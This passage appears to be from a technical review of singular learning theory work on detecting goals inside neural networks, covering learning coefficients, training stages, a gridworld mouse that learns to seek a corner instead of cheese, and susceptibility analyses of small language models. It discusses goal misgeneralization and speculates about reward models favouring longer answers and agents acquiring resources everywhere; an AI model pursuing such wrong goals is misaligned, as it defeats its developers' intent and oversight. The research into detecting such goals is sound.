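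They hoped to detect when such changes happen, trace each one to a subset of the weights, and relate it to the structure already in the network. Other researchers would then know when and where to look with their own tools. In the best case, developers could prevent misaligned values or deceptiveness from forming, or stop a training run when they detected such a change. The proposal also listed ways it could fail. Sudden changes might produce only a few of the important structures, or happen so often that nobody could sort through them. Each change might involve most of the network, or the resulting structures might be too isolated to explain the network as a whole.

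John Wentworth argued in a comment on the proposal that its authors had undersold their case. When a network changes slowly, observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to react. Sudden changes give no such warning, so they are the most important to detect. This argument doesn't depend on singular learning theory, but it does require a way to notice the change in time. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the proposal, told another commenter that the learning coefficient had seemed to respond to changes earlier than performance did, but he didn't know if it would respond early enough to catch a structure as it began to form.

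Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a learning-theoretic approach to alignment, later reviewed the proposal and called it one of the most interesting research agendas in the field, but she wasn't convinced that sudden changes should be its central subject. Singular learning theory might explain how networks generalize whether or not they learn in stages, and she thought alignment needs that explanation more than an account of sudden changes. She also noted that the theory doesn't connect ideal Bayesian inference to ordinary training or explain what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models.

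### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried the approach on two small transformers. One had about 3 million weights and learned to predict text. The other had about 50,000 and learned a form of linear regression in which it had to predict the next output of a hidden linear rule after seeing several inputs and outputs.

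They estimated the learning coefficient throughout training and divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly levelled off. A stage in their paper is therefore a period when the coefficient is rising or falling, whereas a stage in the work on the mouse is a period of steady behaviour.

The curve divided the language model's training into five stages, and the researchers then looked for changes in the model that coincided with them. In the first stage, the model learned which word tends to follow which. In the second, it learned common longer phrases. Heads that attend to the previous word formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. The regression model first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use the examples, and finally specialized in the kind of data it had trained on. The researchers found similar stages when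 they repeated training from different random starting points. Standard measures of curvature didn't show the boundaries between the regression model's stages.

This is good evidence that changes in the coefficient often accompany changes in how a network computes. But all these structures are ways of predicting the next item in a sequence, and none of them is a goal. Hoogland and colleagues also identified the structures with tests designed to detect them. They chose a type of model in which other researchers had already described induction heads, so that they could compare results. To recognize when a goal forms, researchers would need a similar test for goals.

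### From loss to regret

A language model trains on a fixed set of texts that contain the right answers. A mouse in a gridworld only receives rewards, and its training data change as its policy changes. Elliott and colleagues had to extend the theory to handle both differences.

To deal with rewards, they borrowed a principle from control theory that treats an outcome as exponentially less probable the more it costs. The cost of an episode τ is

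g(τ) = V*(s₀) − r(τ)

where V*(s₀) is the best achievable expected return from the starting state and r(τ) is the return that the mouse got. If a mouse starts eight steps from the cheese and takes twelve steps to reach it, the cost at a discount factor of 0.98 is 0.98⁷ − 0.98¹¹, or about 0.07.

The changing data require a correction, because the episodes come from earlier versions of the policy. The regret of a candidate w is estimated by

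Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ [ q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ) ] · g(τᵢ)

where wᵢ are the weights that produced episode i, and q_w(τ) is the probability of episode τ under weights w. If the candidate is twice as likely to produce an episode as the policy that actually produced it, the episode counts double. The generalized posterior is then proportional to exp(−nGₙ(w)) times the prior.

Their theorem mainly requires that no possible episode has a negative cost. This holds in the mouse's grid because a move always has the same effect. It could fail on an icy floor, where the same move could have different effects. If the best policy reached the cheese only three times in four, a successful episode would have a return of 1, above the best average of 0.75, so its cost would be −0.25.

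When the cheese sometimes moves, a corner-seeking policy can at best have lower regret than its neighbours, because cheese-seeking policies have lower regret still. For such a policy, the formula holds only if the variance of the estimated difference in regret between the policy and its neighbours shrinks at least as fast as the difference itself. The main condition guarantees this for policies with the lowest possible regret, but researchers have to check it separately for other policies.

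The proof also assumes that the network's outputs depend very smoothly on its weights. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the network in the experiment, because its ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero and so have a kink at zero. This doesn't invalidate the experiment, because Elliott and colleagues used the theorem only to predict that regret would fall in sudden steps with plateaus in between, and that the learning coefficient would rise at each step.

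### The mouse's three stages

They trained the mouse with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. Each weight update used 9,600 episodes of up to 64 steps. A full run had 8,138 updates, or about 78 million episodes, and took roughly three hours on one graphics card. They tried four values of alpha from 0.4 to 0.7 and three discount factors from 0.97 to 0.99, with 14 or 15 runs for each combination.

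Most runs at alpha = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98 went through three stages:

- In the up-or-left stage, the mouse moves up with probability 0.5 and left with probability 0.5, whatever it sees. It always ends up in the top-left corner if the episode lasts long enough, but it wastes steps bumping into walls.
- In the corner-seeking stage, it takes a shortest path to the corner and chooses one that goes through the cheese if it can.
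- In the cheese-seeking stage, it takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever the cheese is.

The up-or-left mouse reaches the corner without using any information about where it is. This is a clear example of a policy that reliably produces an outcome but probably doesn't have it as a goal.

The corner-seeking mouse isn't purely corner-seeking. In 4,235 of the 14,520 states, the cheese is neither below the mouse nor to its right, and in all of these the mouse takes a shortest path to it. As a result, the mouse gets the cheese in 57.5 per cent of training episodes at alpha = 0.6. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, so these successful episodes don't show whether it would have continued to the corner. It could want the corner and prefer routes with cheese on them, or it could want the cheese but not have learned to move down or right.

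Some runs skipped the corner-seeking stage. With a discount factor of 0.99 and alpha at 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse always went directly from moving up or left to seeking the cheese. With a discount factor of 0.98 and alpha at 0.7, it did so in some runs. A few runs included another stage, in which the mouse found the cheese unless it was on one particular side. An agent can therefore reach the same final behaviour through different stages, and researchers can't assume that an agent lacks a goal just because it skipped a stage.

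### How the coefficient changed

Elliott and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient at six points in each stage of 25 runs with alpha = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98. Each estimate took about five hours on one graphics card, longer than it took to train the mouse.

| Stage | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Corner-seeking | 126.2 | 47.0 |
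| Cheese-seeking | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The coefficient rose quickly at each transition, as predicted. The values for the last two stages vary so much that one estimate wouldn't always identify the stage. If both sets of values followed bell curves, a cutoff at 200 would misclassify about 6 per cent of each.

The overall size of the weights rose smoothly during training, without steps, which suggests that the coefficient doesn't simply reflect weight size. To test whether the coefficient is just regret in another form, Elliott and colleagues compared how much it changed per unit change in regret at the two transitions, using the 23 runs that had all three stages. The rates differed by more than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.0001). This rules out a straight-line relationship between regret and the coefficient, but not a curved one.

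The corner-seeking value of 126.2 needs some caution. Training eventually lowers regret from that policy, and if the sampler did the same, the estimate would be too low. Elliott and colleagues chose sampling settings that prevented this, so the value partly depends on how tightly those settings confined the sampler.

In every run, the coefficient gradually fell during the cheese-seeking stage while the policy hardly changed, which is consistent with the theory that learning favours simpler solutions. A change in the coefficient therefore doesn't always mean a change of goal. This stage also qualifies Wentworth's argument, because someone observing only behaviour would miss the slow change inside the network.

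### How a simpler policy with the wrong goal can win

Many people assume that a partly trained agent has a rough version of the policy it will have later, and that more training will refine it. Elliott and colleagues suggest that it may instead have a different and simpler policy, which the posterior prefers at that amount of data. Let δG be the extra regret of the simpler policy and δλ the extra complexity of the better one. By the free energy formula, the posterior switches to the better policy after n* episodes, where

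n* / log n* = δλ / δG

The estimates for the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking stages give δλ = 328.7 − 126.2 = 202.5. If corner-seeking has 0.1 more regret, then n*/log n* = 202.5/0.1 = 2,025, so n* is about 20,000. With fewer episodes than that, the posterior favors corner-seeking despite its higher regret.

An ideal corner-seeking mouse gets no reward in the 10,285 states where it can't reach the cheese by moving up and left. With a discount factor of 0.98, its average loss is about 0.62 when the cheese is always in a random cell, so the real gap in regret is about 0.62 times alpha. The table assumes that the difference in coefficients stays at 202.5.

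| Alpha | Extra regret of corner-seeking | Episodes before the posterior switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 4,600 |
| 0.16 | 0.10 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0062 | 420,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.00062 | 5 million |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

At alpha = 0.6, the designer can see from the training score that something is wrong. At alpha = 0.001, the score is almost perfect, but an ideal Bayesian learner would still prefer the corner for millions of episodes. Langosco and colleagues had already suggested that a bias towards simplicity is the main cause of goal misgeneralization.

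However, the formula does not predict when the mouse switches in the actual experiment. The table puts the switch at 4,600 examples, which is less than half of the first batch. In the example run that Elliott and colleagues describe, at alpha = 0.6, the mouse was still corner-seeking after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million episodes. If every episode counts as one example, an ideal Bayesian learner would by then give corner-seeking almost no probability, so complexity can't be the reason the mouse kept going to the corner. More likely, gradient descent needed a long time to find a path to the better policy.

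Perhaps n should grow much more slowly than the number of episodes, since each update moves the weights only slightly. But nobody has worked out how to convert episodes to n, which is the first gap that Kosoy identified. Elliott and colleagues claim only that the theory predicts the general pattern.

Even the general pattern has an exception. They fitted a formula for the number of updates between the start of the up-or-left stage and the start of the corner-seeking stage:

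−180.2 + 687.9·α + 15.1·h, where h = 1/(1 − discount factor)

At alpha = 0.6, raising the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.98 delays the transition from about 740 updates to 990. This fits the theory, because a more patient mouse loses less reward by wasting steps. Raising alpha from 0.4 to 0.6 at a discount factor of 0.98 also delays the transition, from about 850 updates to 990. But the transition reduces regret more at higher alpha, since the up-or-left mouse often misses cheese that a corner-seeking mouse would pass through. The theory therefore predicts an earlier transition, unless the coefficients also depend on alpha in a way that cancels the effect.

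Elliott and colleagues think the same trade-off may apply to more advanced systems. A reward model, which learns to predict human preferences, might learn to favor longer answers because this is simpler than recognizing good ones. An agent trained in many environments might learn to acquire resources everywhere because this is simpler than learning a separate strategy for each. These hypotheses are reasonable, but the mouse experiment doesn't test them.

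### Where the stage labels came from

The stage labels come from the mouse's behaviour. A policy gives four probabilities for each of the 14,520 states, so it can be treated as a point in a 58,080-dimensional space. Elliott and colleagues defined each stage as a point or region in this space. The corner-seeking region, for example, contains policies that never move right or down and head straight for the cheese when it is directly above or directly to the left. A program measured the current policy's distance from each region and assigned the label if the distance was less than 15 per cent of the maximum. With a threshold below 5 per cent, the program found no stages. With thresholds between 8 and 16 per cent, the time from the corner-seeking stage to the cheese-seeking stage stayed within 25 per cent of its original value, so the labels don't depend much on the exact threshold in that range.

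The researchers already knew which behaviours to look for, and the program used the policy in every state, including those where the cheese had moved. The coefficient played no part in choosing the labels. Its curve alone would show that the network had become more complex at two points in training, but not that the mouse had switched from the corner to the cheese. Rows and columns can also be swapped throughout a training run, so a mouse that starts by seeking the top-right corner can have exactly the same curve as one that starts by seeking the bottom-left.

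One measurement by Elliott and colleagues comes closer to detecting a change of goal. For mice that had trained with moving cheese, they estimated the coefficients using only levels with the cheese in the corner. Both policies have zero regret on these levels, but the coefficient often still showed the transition between them as a spike or a sudden change of slope. This is evidence that the geometry can reflect a difference in how a mouse generalizes, even when the estimate uses no levels with the cheese elsewhere.

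These estimates were noisy, varying much more within and between runs than estimates on the full training data. The researchers thought that better sampling settings might help. They still needed the behavioural labels to know what the spikes meant. For now, developers could use such a signal to choose which saved copies of a network to test more carefully, which is the more modest aim of the 2023 proposal. The signal would be less useful for a mouse that trains at alpha = 0, because it may never switch from the corner to the cheese, leaving no transition to detect even though its goal is wrong.

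### Predicting goals from training history

Another approach predicts what an agent will pursue from what it trained on. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects in 8 by 8 mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on one and then another. In some cases the mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

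The agents' preferences between objects were mostly consistent, though nothing in training required this. When the researchers scored each object using three quarters of an agent's choices, the scores predicted the more popular object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds. Training on a red diamond and then a red cross mainly strengthened an agent's preference for red, and left it with a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

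To explain these patterns, Brown and Young took inspiration from psychological models of how animals learn associations. Their model, which they call latent policy gradients, describes an agent with ten variables, w. The value of an object with features φ is

v(φ) = φ · Sw

where S is a table of numbers that determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. The probability that the agent goes to an object, when the alternative is to reach nothing, is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). The model simulates training by adjusting w to make the agent more likely to reach its training goal. If training continues long enough, the value of that goal approaches a constant, 1/τ, which their fitted numbers put at 1.43. Other objects gain value according to their similarity to the goal.

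Starting from w = 0 for simplicity, their fitted numbers give these values after training on a red cross:

| Object | Predicted value |
|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | 0.90 |
| Red ring | 0.35 |
| Blue ring | −0.18 |

The model therefore predicts that the agent will prefer a blue cross to a red ring, choosing the cross about 63 per cent of the time when it reaches either object. The outcome test requires this kind of prediction, which the learning coefficient can't provide.

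With 57 fitted numbers shared by all the agents, the model predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.7 per cent of clear cases. The figure fell to 79.0 per cent when the researchers recalculated the preferences without episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last training goal scored 77.3 and 71.7 per cent respectively. When the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one training goal, it predicted the preferences of agents with two training goals better than the alternatives did.

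Brown and Young also found that reversing the order of two goals with a shared feature could change an agent's preferences considerably. The posterior of an ideal Bayesian learner doesn't depend on the order of its data, so the free energy formula can't explain this effect. But the effect may be small overall, since a version of their model that ignored the order was almost as accurate, at 87.1 per cent.

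Brown and Young fitted the ten variables behind these predictions to the agents' behaviour and did not look for them in the networks' 4.8 million weights. They therefore identified no structure that an experimenter could edit in the redirection test, or look for in a competent system that lacks the goal. They also used only one network architecture, one training algorithm and one run for each training sequence. The agents' preference for shape over colour probably reflects the type of network. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

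The two researchers want to extend this work to language models. They propose to describe a model's goals and motivations with variables that lie between its behaviour and its internal workings, and to predict how training changes those variables. For this to work, they must find variables that they can predict from training alone and that still work for new kinds of training. Nobody has directly shown that such variables exist for language models.

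The two approaches could support each other. Researchers could fit a model of this kind to mouse runs at several values of alpha, then use it to predict when a new mouse will switch from the corner to the cheese. If the coefficient measured on corner levels changed at the predicted time, and stayed the same in runs with no predicted switch, they would have a better reason to connect the change in geometry with the change of goal. They would still need to move the cheese to check the prediction.

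## How susceptibilities are computed, and what they found in language models

A learning coefficient describes a network on one set of data, while a susceptibility describes how the network would respond if that data changed slightly. Researchers can calculate a susceptibility for every combination of a network component and a pattern in the data, so a single network yields thousands of them. If part of a network served a goal, it might respond distinctively to data connected with that goal.

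### From a change in the data to a covariance

Suppose a network has trained on general text, and researchers want to know how it would respond to slightly more computer code. They imagine a mixture in which a share h of the data is code and the rest is general text. The loss on the mixture is

L_h(w) = L(w) + h·ΔL(w)

where ΔL is the loss on code minus the loss on general text. A different loss gives a different local posterior, which changes the average of any quantity φ that depends on the weights. This quantity is the observable. If ⟨φ⟩_h is its average when the share of code is h, the susceptibility is

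χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, evaluated at h = 0

The average is a ratio of two integrals, where π(w) is the factor that keeps the weights close to w*:

⟨φ⟩_h = ∫ φ·exp(−nβL_h)·π dw / ∫ exp(−nβL_h)·π dw

Differentiating the exponential with respect to h multiplies it by −nβΔL. The numerator therefore contributes −nβ⟨φΔL⟩, and the denominator, by the quotient rule, contributes +nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Together they give

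d⟨φ⟩_h/dh = −nβ·( ⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ )

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Dividing by nβ leaves

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Physicists call this result the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. It connects how a system responds to a small push with how it fluctuates without one. The covariance involves only the original posterior, so researchers don't have to retrain the network on more code. They sample weights around w*, record φ and ΔL at each sample, and calculate the covariance.

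We can check this on the loss w²/2 with nβ = 10, ignoring the pull towards w*. The perturbation ΔL = w² amounts to mixing in data whose loss is three times as steep. The posterior is then a bell curve with variance 1/(10(1 + 2h)). We take the unperturbed loss, w²/2, as the observable, so its average is 1/(20(1 + 2h)). At h = 0 this average is 0.05 and changes at a rate of −0.1 as h increases. Dividing that rate by nβ gives a susceptibility of −0.01.

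The covariance gives the same answer without changing h. The unperturbed posterior is a bell curve with variance 0.1, so the variance of w² is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. The covariance of w²/2 and w² is half of this, 0.01, so χ is −0.01.

The susceptibility in this example would be zero if the observable were the perturbed loss instead of the unperturbed loss. The average perturbed loss is 0.05 at every h, because a bowl with one weight has a learning coefficient of 1/2 however steep it is. With the unperturbed loss, the susceptibility isn't zero even though the coefficient doesn't change, so this example doesn't fit the description in *Structural Inference* of a susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the learning coefficient. A susceptibility can therefore reflect changes in steepness that don't affect the coefficient.

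Other choices in the same example give different results:

| Perturbation | Observable | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| w² | w²/2 | −0.01 |
| −w² | w²/2 | 0.01 |
| w | w²/2 | 0 |
| w | w | −0.1 |

The perturbation w moves the bottom of the bowl sideways without changing its shape. To first order, the average position of the weight changes but the average of w²/2 doesn't, so a researcher who looked only at the loss would miss the shift. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain more generally that the choice of observable determines which features of the loss surface a susceptibility reflects.

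### Parts that respond together

To study one component of a network, such as an attention head, researchers sample only that component's weights, as they do when estimating a component's learning coefficient. The observable is the resulting rise in loss. They have to repeat this for every component, which is the main obstacle to using the method on large models.

The change in the data can be as small as making one token (a word or piece of a word) slightly more frequent in one context. ΔL is then the loss on that token minus the average loss. The susceptibility for any new body of text is the average of these single-token susceptibilities over its tokens.

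A negative susceptibility means that changes to a head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, as one would expect if the head helps to predict that token. *Structural Inference* calls this expression. A positive susceptibility, called suppression, means that such changes tend to make the token more likely. The researchers first subtract each head's average, so the signs are relative to the head's typical response.

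The results form a response matrix, with a row for each token in its context and a column for each component. To interpret it, *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) borrows a working definition of structure from physics and biology, in which parts that respond together belong to the same structure. Biologists, for example, expose cells to drugs and other conditions, measure the activity of thousands of genes, and group genes whose activity rises and falls together into modules. Applying the same reasoning to the components of a network is called structural inference.

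Elliott and Murfet illustrate the idea with a simulated magnet, a 20 by 20 grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They removed spins to make a wall between two regions on the right, leaving both open to a third region on the left. They chose two spins in each region and calculated how each covaried with the total spin of every region. Each chosen spin covaried most strongly with its own region, with values of about 25 to 41. For the spins on the right, the values for the region across the wall were only 0 to 1. Someone who had never seen the grid could work out most of its layout from these numbers.

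The layout shows up only at some temperatures. In a similar simulation with a small gap in the wall, a spin at intermediate temperatures covaried more than 25 times as strongly with spins on its own side as with those on the other. Near the critical temperature, where distant spins begin to align, the ratio fell towards 1. The inverse temperature β plays the same role in a network, so a structure could be present but not show up at the chosen β.

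The magnet has structure in this sense, since the matrix shows which spins are connected, but it has no purpose. To call a group of components a goal, researchers would therefore need evidence of what the group does, as well as evidence that it is a group.

### Recovering the induction circuit

*Structural Inference* applied the method to the transformer with 3 million weights in which some of the same researchers had already identified heads for induction and for multigrams. The transformer has two layers, each with eight attention heads. The researchers took 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code and legal text, and calculated each head's susceptibility for each token. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of heads whose responses vary most from token to token, then the combination that accounts for as much of the remaining variation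 as possible, and so on.

| Pattern in the responses | Share of variation, first layer | Share of variation, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| All heads respond alike, mostly according to where words begin and end | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| The induction circuit responds differently from the other heads | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| Some heads respond differently to closing brackets | 0.73% | 0.11% |

The second pattern separated five heads from all the others. Two of the five are induction heads, which continue repeated phrases. The other three attend to the previous or current word and supply the induction heads with information. The five heads tended to express induction patterns, while the rest, including the six multigram heads in the second layer, tended to suppress them. The same split appeared in all four copies of the model that the researchers trained from different starting points.

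The third pattern is less clear. Of the five heads with positive weights in it, three were already known to help match brackets.

This is good evidence that susceptibilities can group heads by function. The analysis had no information about which heads were which, and the susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with the effect of disabling a head, so they weren't just repeating that earlier test. But the researchers could call the group an induction circuit only because some of them had already worked out by other means what those heads do. The distinction they were looking for also accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation. If a goal had an effect that small, someone who didn't already know about it could easily mistake it for noise.

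### How the pattern develops

Wang and Baker's team followed the same model through training. The model has 16 heads, so each token has 16 susceptibilities, which can be treated as a point in 16-dimensional space. The researchers plotted these points with UMAP, a program that draws them in two or three dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. They coloured each point by which of eight kinds of token it represented, such as word endings, numbers and induction patterns.

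The result is a long, thin shape that they call the rainbow serpent. It is long because the heads mostly respond alike, as in the earlier analysis. The colours were mixed at step 900 of about 50,000 and still largely mixed at step 9,000. By step 17,500 the body had thickened, with induction patterns along one side and word endings along the other. Over that period, the induction circuit's direction's share of the variation among induction tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. Other measurements had already shown that the induction circuit forms at this time.

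The picture also showed an unexpected group of spaces, tabs and line breaks, which separated from the body around step 9,000 and later rejoined it as what Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin. The tokens in the fin follow other spaces, and on average, the further out a token lies, the more spaces come before it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, perhaps using many heads at once, but they don't yet know how.

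The spacing fin matters for the search for goals because nobody had to guess in advance that it existed. It suggests that susceptibilities can reveal a structure spread across a network, which would be useful if goals are spread out too. However, the evidence that the model counts spaces is a correlation between susceptibilities and the number of spaces. To confirm that it does, someone would need to alter the responsible weights and check that the model can no longer count them. The fin may also be prominent because the way this model divides text into tokens makes separate spaces unusually common. UMAP can distort distances, so the researchers relied only on large features that they could check in the original data.

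The four copies of the model used different heads for the same tasks but developed a similar overall shape. If this also holds for other networks, researchers could compare responses between networks without first matching their heads.

### Five hundred and ten clusters

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) then studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 text collections, including code, scientific papers and legal documents. The title compares the method to spectroscopy, in which chemists identify a molecule's structure from the frequencies of light it absorbs.

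The researchers first removed the response that all heads share, which would otherwise have dominated the comparison. Next they linked each token to the tokens with the most similar susceptibilities, and looked for groups with many links inside and few leading out. They used conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead out of it. Conductance is about 1 for a random group and much lower for a well-separated cluster. After each search, they removed the tokens just examined and searched again.

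This produced 510 clusters. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels and the researchers checked them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90 per cent of their tokens. The largest clusters held thousands of tokens, including one of prepositions with 7,071, and others held fewer than a hundred.

Identical tokens can fall in different clusters when their uses differ. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from an asterisk that marks italics, and an opening bracket in f(x) is in a different cluster from one in a list of options such as (a). Different tokens can also share a cluster, as "will", "must", "should" and "would" do when they follow a subject. This suggests that susceptibilities reflect how a token is used in its context.

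Gordon and colleagues offer a theory of why this happens. They describe the statistics of text as a sum of modes, each linking certain contexts to certain continuations. After a full stop, for example, one mode might cover the usual mix of continuations and another might distinguish contexts that lead to a capitalized word from those that lead to a new line. A token's susceptibilities are then a weighted sum, apart from a constant:

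susceptibility of a token = Σ (how far each mode explains the token) × (how strongly the network responds to that mode)

The first factor depends only on the text and the second only on the network. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. If the network hasn't learned a distinction, tokens that differ only in that respect will fall in the same cluster. The theory can't be checked mode by mode, since nobody knows the true statistics of text, but it offers an explanation for the clusters.

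Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with the features that sparse autoencoders find in a network's activations. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) matched a feature that responded unusually strongly to the cluster's tokens. The features came from Pythia-70M, a model five times larger, because none were available for Pythia-14M. The agreement is encouraging because one method perturbs weights and the other analyses activations, but the researchers warn against making too much of the figure. Their method puts each token in at most one cluster, while several features can respond to the same token. Some clusters also consist of a single token in similar contexts, and a feature for that token alone might be enough to produce a match.

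They also looked at larger models in the Pythia family, with up to 1.4 billion weights. The clusters from Pythia-14M had conductance well below 1 in all of these models, so the groupings are not peculiar to one small model. But this test checks only whether the Pythia-14M clusters persist, so it could not detect a new kind of structure that appeared only at 1.4 billion weights. When the researchers searched the larger models for clusters from scratch, they found fewer, between 241 and 358. They suspect that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in larger models, and that a model that responds to more patterns may have less distinct clusters. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on the largest current models.

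### Networks that learn from physical data

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used physical quantities to change the data, instead of upweighting one token at a time.

In their first experiment, a transformer with 15 million weights learned to generate 16 by 16 grids. Each cell was occupied with probability h, and the training data included only grids that percolate, meaning that a connected cluster of occupied cells spans the grid from bottom to top. The susceptibility of the overall loss reflected little more than how well the network had adjusted to grids of different densities. The researchers then counted only the losses at critical cells, which must be occupied for the grid to percolate, given the earlier cells. This suggested that percolation is easier to learn from sparser grids.

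They tested this prediction by retraining the network. Networks trained with extra sparse grids learned to generate tall clusters sooner, and those trained with extra dense grids learned to do so later. This is stronger evidence than a match with known structures, because the susceptibilities correctly predicted the outcome of an experiment.

In the second experiment, a transformer learned to predict the motion of particles that fall and collide in a box. There was no ready-made quantity like density to vary, so the researchers introduced one. They took the total force of all collisions in a state x, written ψ(x), and gave more weight to states where it was large:

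q_h(x) ∝ q(x)·exp(h·ψ(x))

The susceptibility then becomes a covariance inside another covariance:

χ ≈ −Cov_w( φ(w), Cov_x( ψ(x), ℓ(x, w) ) )

Here ℓ(x, w) is the loss on state x. For each sampled setting of the weights, the inner covariance measures whether the network does worse on states with more collisions. The outer covariance measures whether this tendency varies with the observable.

When the observable allowed only the attention heads to vary, the susceptibility was positive early in training, then quickly became negative as the network's error on colliding particles fell sharply. The heads had been poorly suited to states with many collisions and became well suited to them. When the observable allowed all the weights to vary, the susceptibility stayed flat. The network and the perturbation were the same in both cases, so whether the new ability was visible depended only on the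 choice of observable.

Hitchcock and colleagues chose collisions because they knew these were the hard part of the task, and attention heads because only the heads carry information between particles. They point out that trying several functions ψ takes little more compute than trying one, since most of the compute goes into sampling the weights. They did not systematically test how the results depend on the sampling settings.

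### Whether any of these findings is a goal

The structures that these studies found fall into a few kinds:

| Kind | Examples | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| The form of a text | Word boundaries, runs of spaces, punctuation | Both language models |
| Copying and matching | Repeated phrases, closing brackets, closing HTML tags | Both language models |
| Grammar and word class | Prepositions, "will" and "must", months | Pythia-14M |
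| Conventions of a subject | Variables in equations, typesetting commands, code | Pythia-14M |
| Physical regularities | Percolating clusters, colliding particles | Transformers trained on simulations |

Most of these are ways of predicting what comes next. None specifies an outcome that the network pursues, so none passes the outcome test. Handling collisions is a capability that a network could use for many goals or none.

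The nearest thing to a goal is the way Pythia-14M handles HTML, the code behind web pages. An opening tag needs a matching closing tag, which may come many words later. Gordon and colleagues found separate clusters for the opening bracket, the tag's name, its attributes, the start of the closing tag and the name inside it. To predict the closing name, the model has to use information about which tag is open. One could describe this as tracking something unfinished until it is complete.

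However, the clusters show only that the model responds similarly to tokens at the same stage of this process, not that it chooses earlier tokens in order to reach the closing tag. A model could produce the right closing tag with a simple rule that tracks the last open tag, without comparing any alternatives. To make a case for a goal, researchers could interrupt the text in unfamiliar ways and see whether the model still returns to a closing tag, then alter the relevant heads and see whether it works towards a different one.

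### Few goals to find, or the wrong probe

The search may have found no goals because these networks contain few or none. The language models were trained only to predict text, with no reward for bringing anything about. They are also tiny. GPT-OSS-20B, which appeared to represent the position of a goal square in a grid, is more than a thousand times larger than Pythia-14M.

This explanation is less convincing for large models trained only on text. People write with aims in mind, and stories describe characters who want things, so a model that could infer what a writer or character wants would make better predictions. Such a model might represent goals, although representing a character's goal is different from pursuing it. A 14-million-weight model in which many clusters concern punctuation may be too small to represent goals.

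The networks may also have contained something goal-like that the method missed. The particle experiment shows how easily this can happen, since the susceptibility of the whole network did not reveal an ability that was clearly developing. The standard measurements on language models might miss a goal for several reasons.

A goal would probably affect many different tokens over a long stretch of text. Its effect on each token might be slight, and the tokens might have little else in common, so a program that clusters individual tokens wouldn't group them by goal. The tokens' susceptibilities might still contain information about the goal. The susceptibility for a body of text is the average over its tokens, so researchers could compare texts in which someone pursues different outcomes and average out the differences between individual words. But they would have to choose those texts in advance,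 which makes the method less appealing as a way to find goals that nobody has thought of.

The clustering also discards the response that all heads share. This is sensible for telling kinds of token apart, and in the smaller model the shared response mostly reflected word boundaries. But if a goal depended on the whole network rather than a few heads, part of its effect might be in the discarded response. The language-model results also come from attention heads, so they would reveal little about a goal that depended mainly on other weights.

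The choice of observable may be a more basic problem. In the worked example, a perturbation that moved the best weight sideways had no first-order effect on the average loss. Data that favoured a different goal might similarly push the weights in a new direction. Real loss surfaces are rarely symmetrical, so a component's loss would probably respond somewhat to this push, but another observable might be much more sensitive to it. For a language model, one could use the probability that it takes a particular action, or the loss on examples where two possible goals lead to different choices.

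Using Hitchcock and colleagues' method, researchers could also let ψ score how strongly a text shows someone pursuing a particular outcome, then measure how each component responds when such texts become more common. A strong response would still be ambiguous, because a model that only predicts such texts well might respond the same way as one that shares the aim.

The findings so far can't settle which explanation is right, because nobody knows whether these models have a goal. A fairer test would use a network that researchers have trained to pursue a goal and whose behaviour they can check in every situation. If they found no trace of the goal in that network's susceptibilities either, a failure of the method would be the more likely explanation.

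## What susceptibilities found in an agent trained by reward

The gridworld mouse suits this fairer test. In their susceptibilities paper, Elliott and colleagues adapted the method of *Structural Inference* to the mouse. They found that starting positions fall into groups with different susceptibilities, and suggest that the network handles these groups with different internal routines. Some of their results conflict with this explanation.

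### Making one starting position more common

With a language model, researchers change the data by making a token slightly more frequent. With the mouse, Elliott and colleagues make one starting state more frequent, where a state is a position for the mouse and a position for the cheese. Let G be the average regret over the training episodes and G_s the regret when the mouse starts in state s. If an extra share h of episodes starts in s, the regret becomes

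G_h = G + h·(G_s − G)

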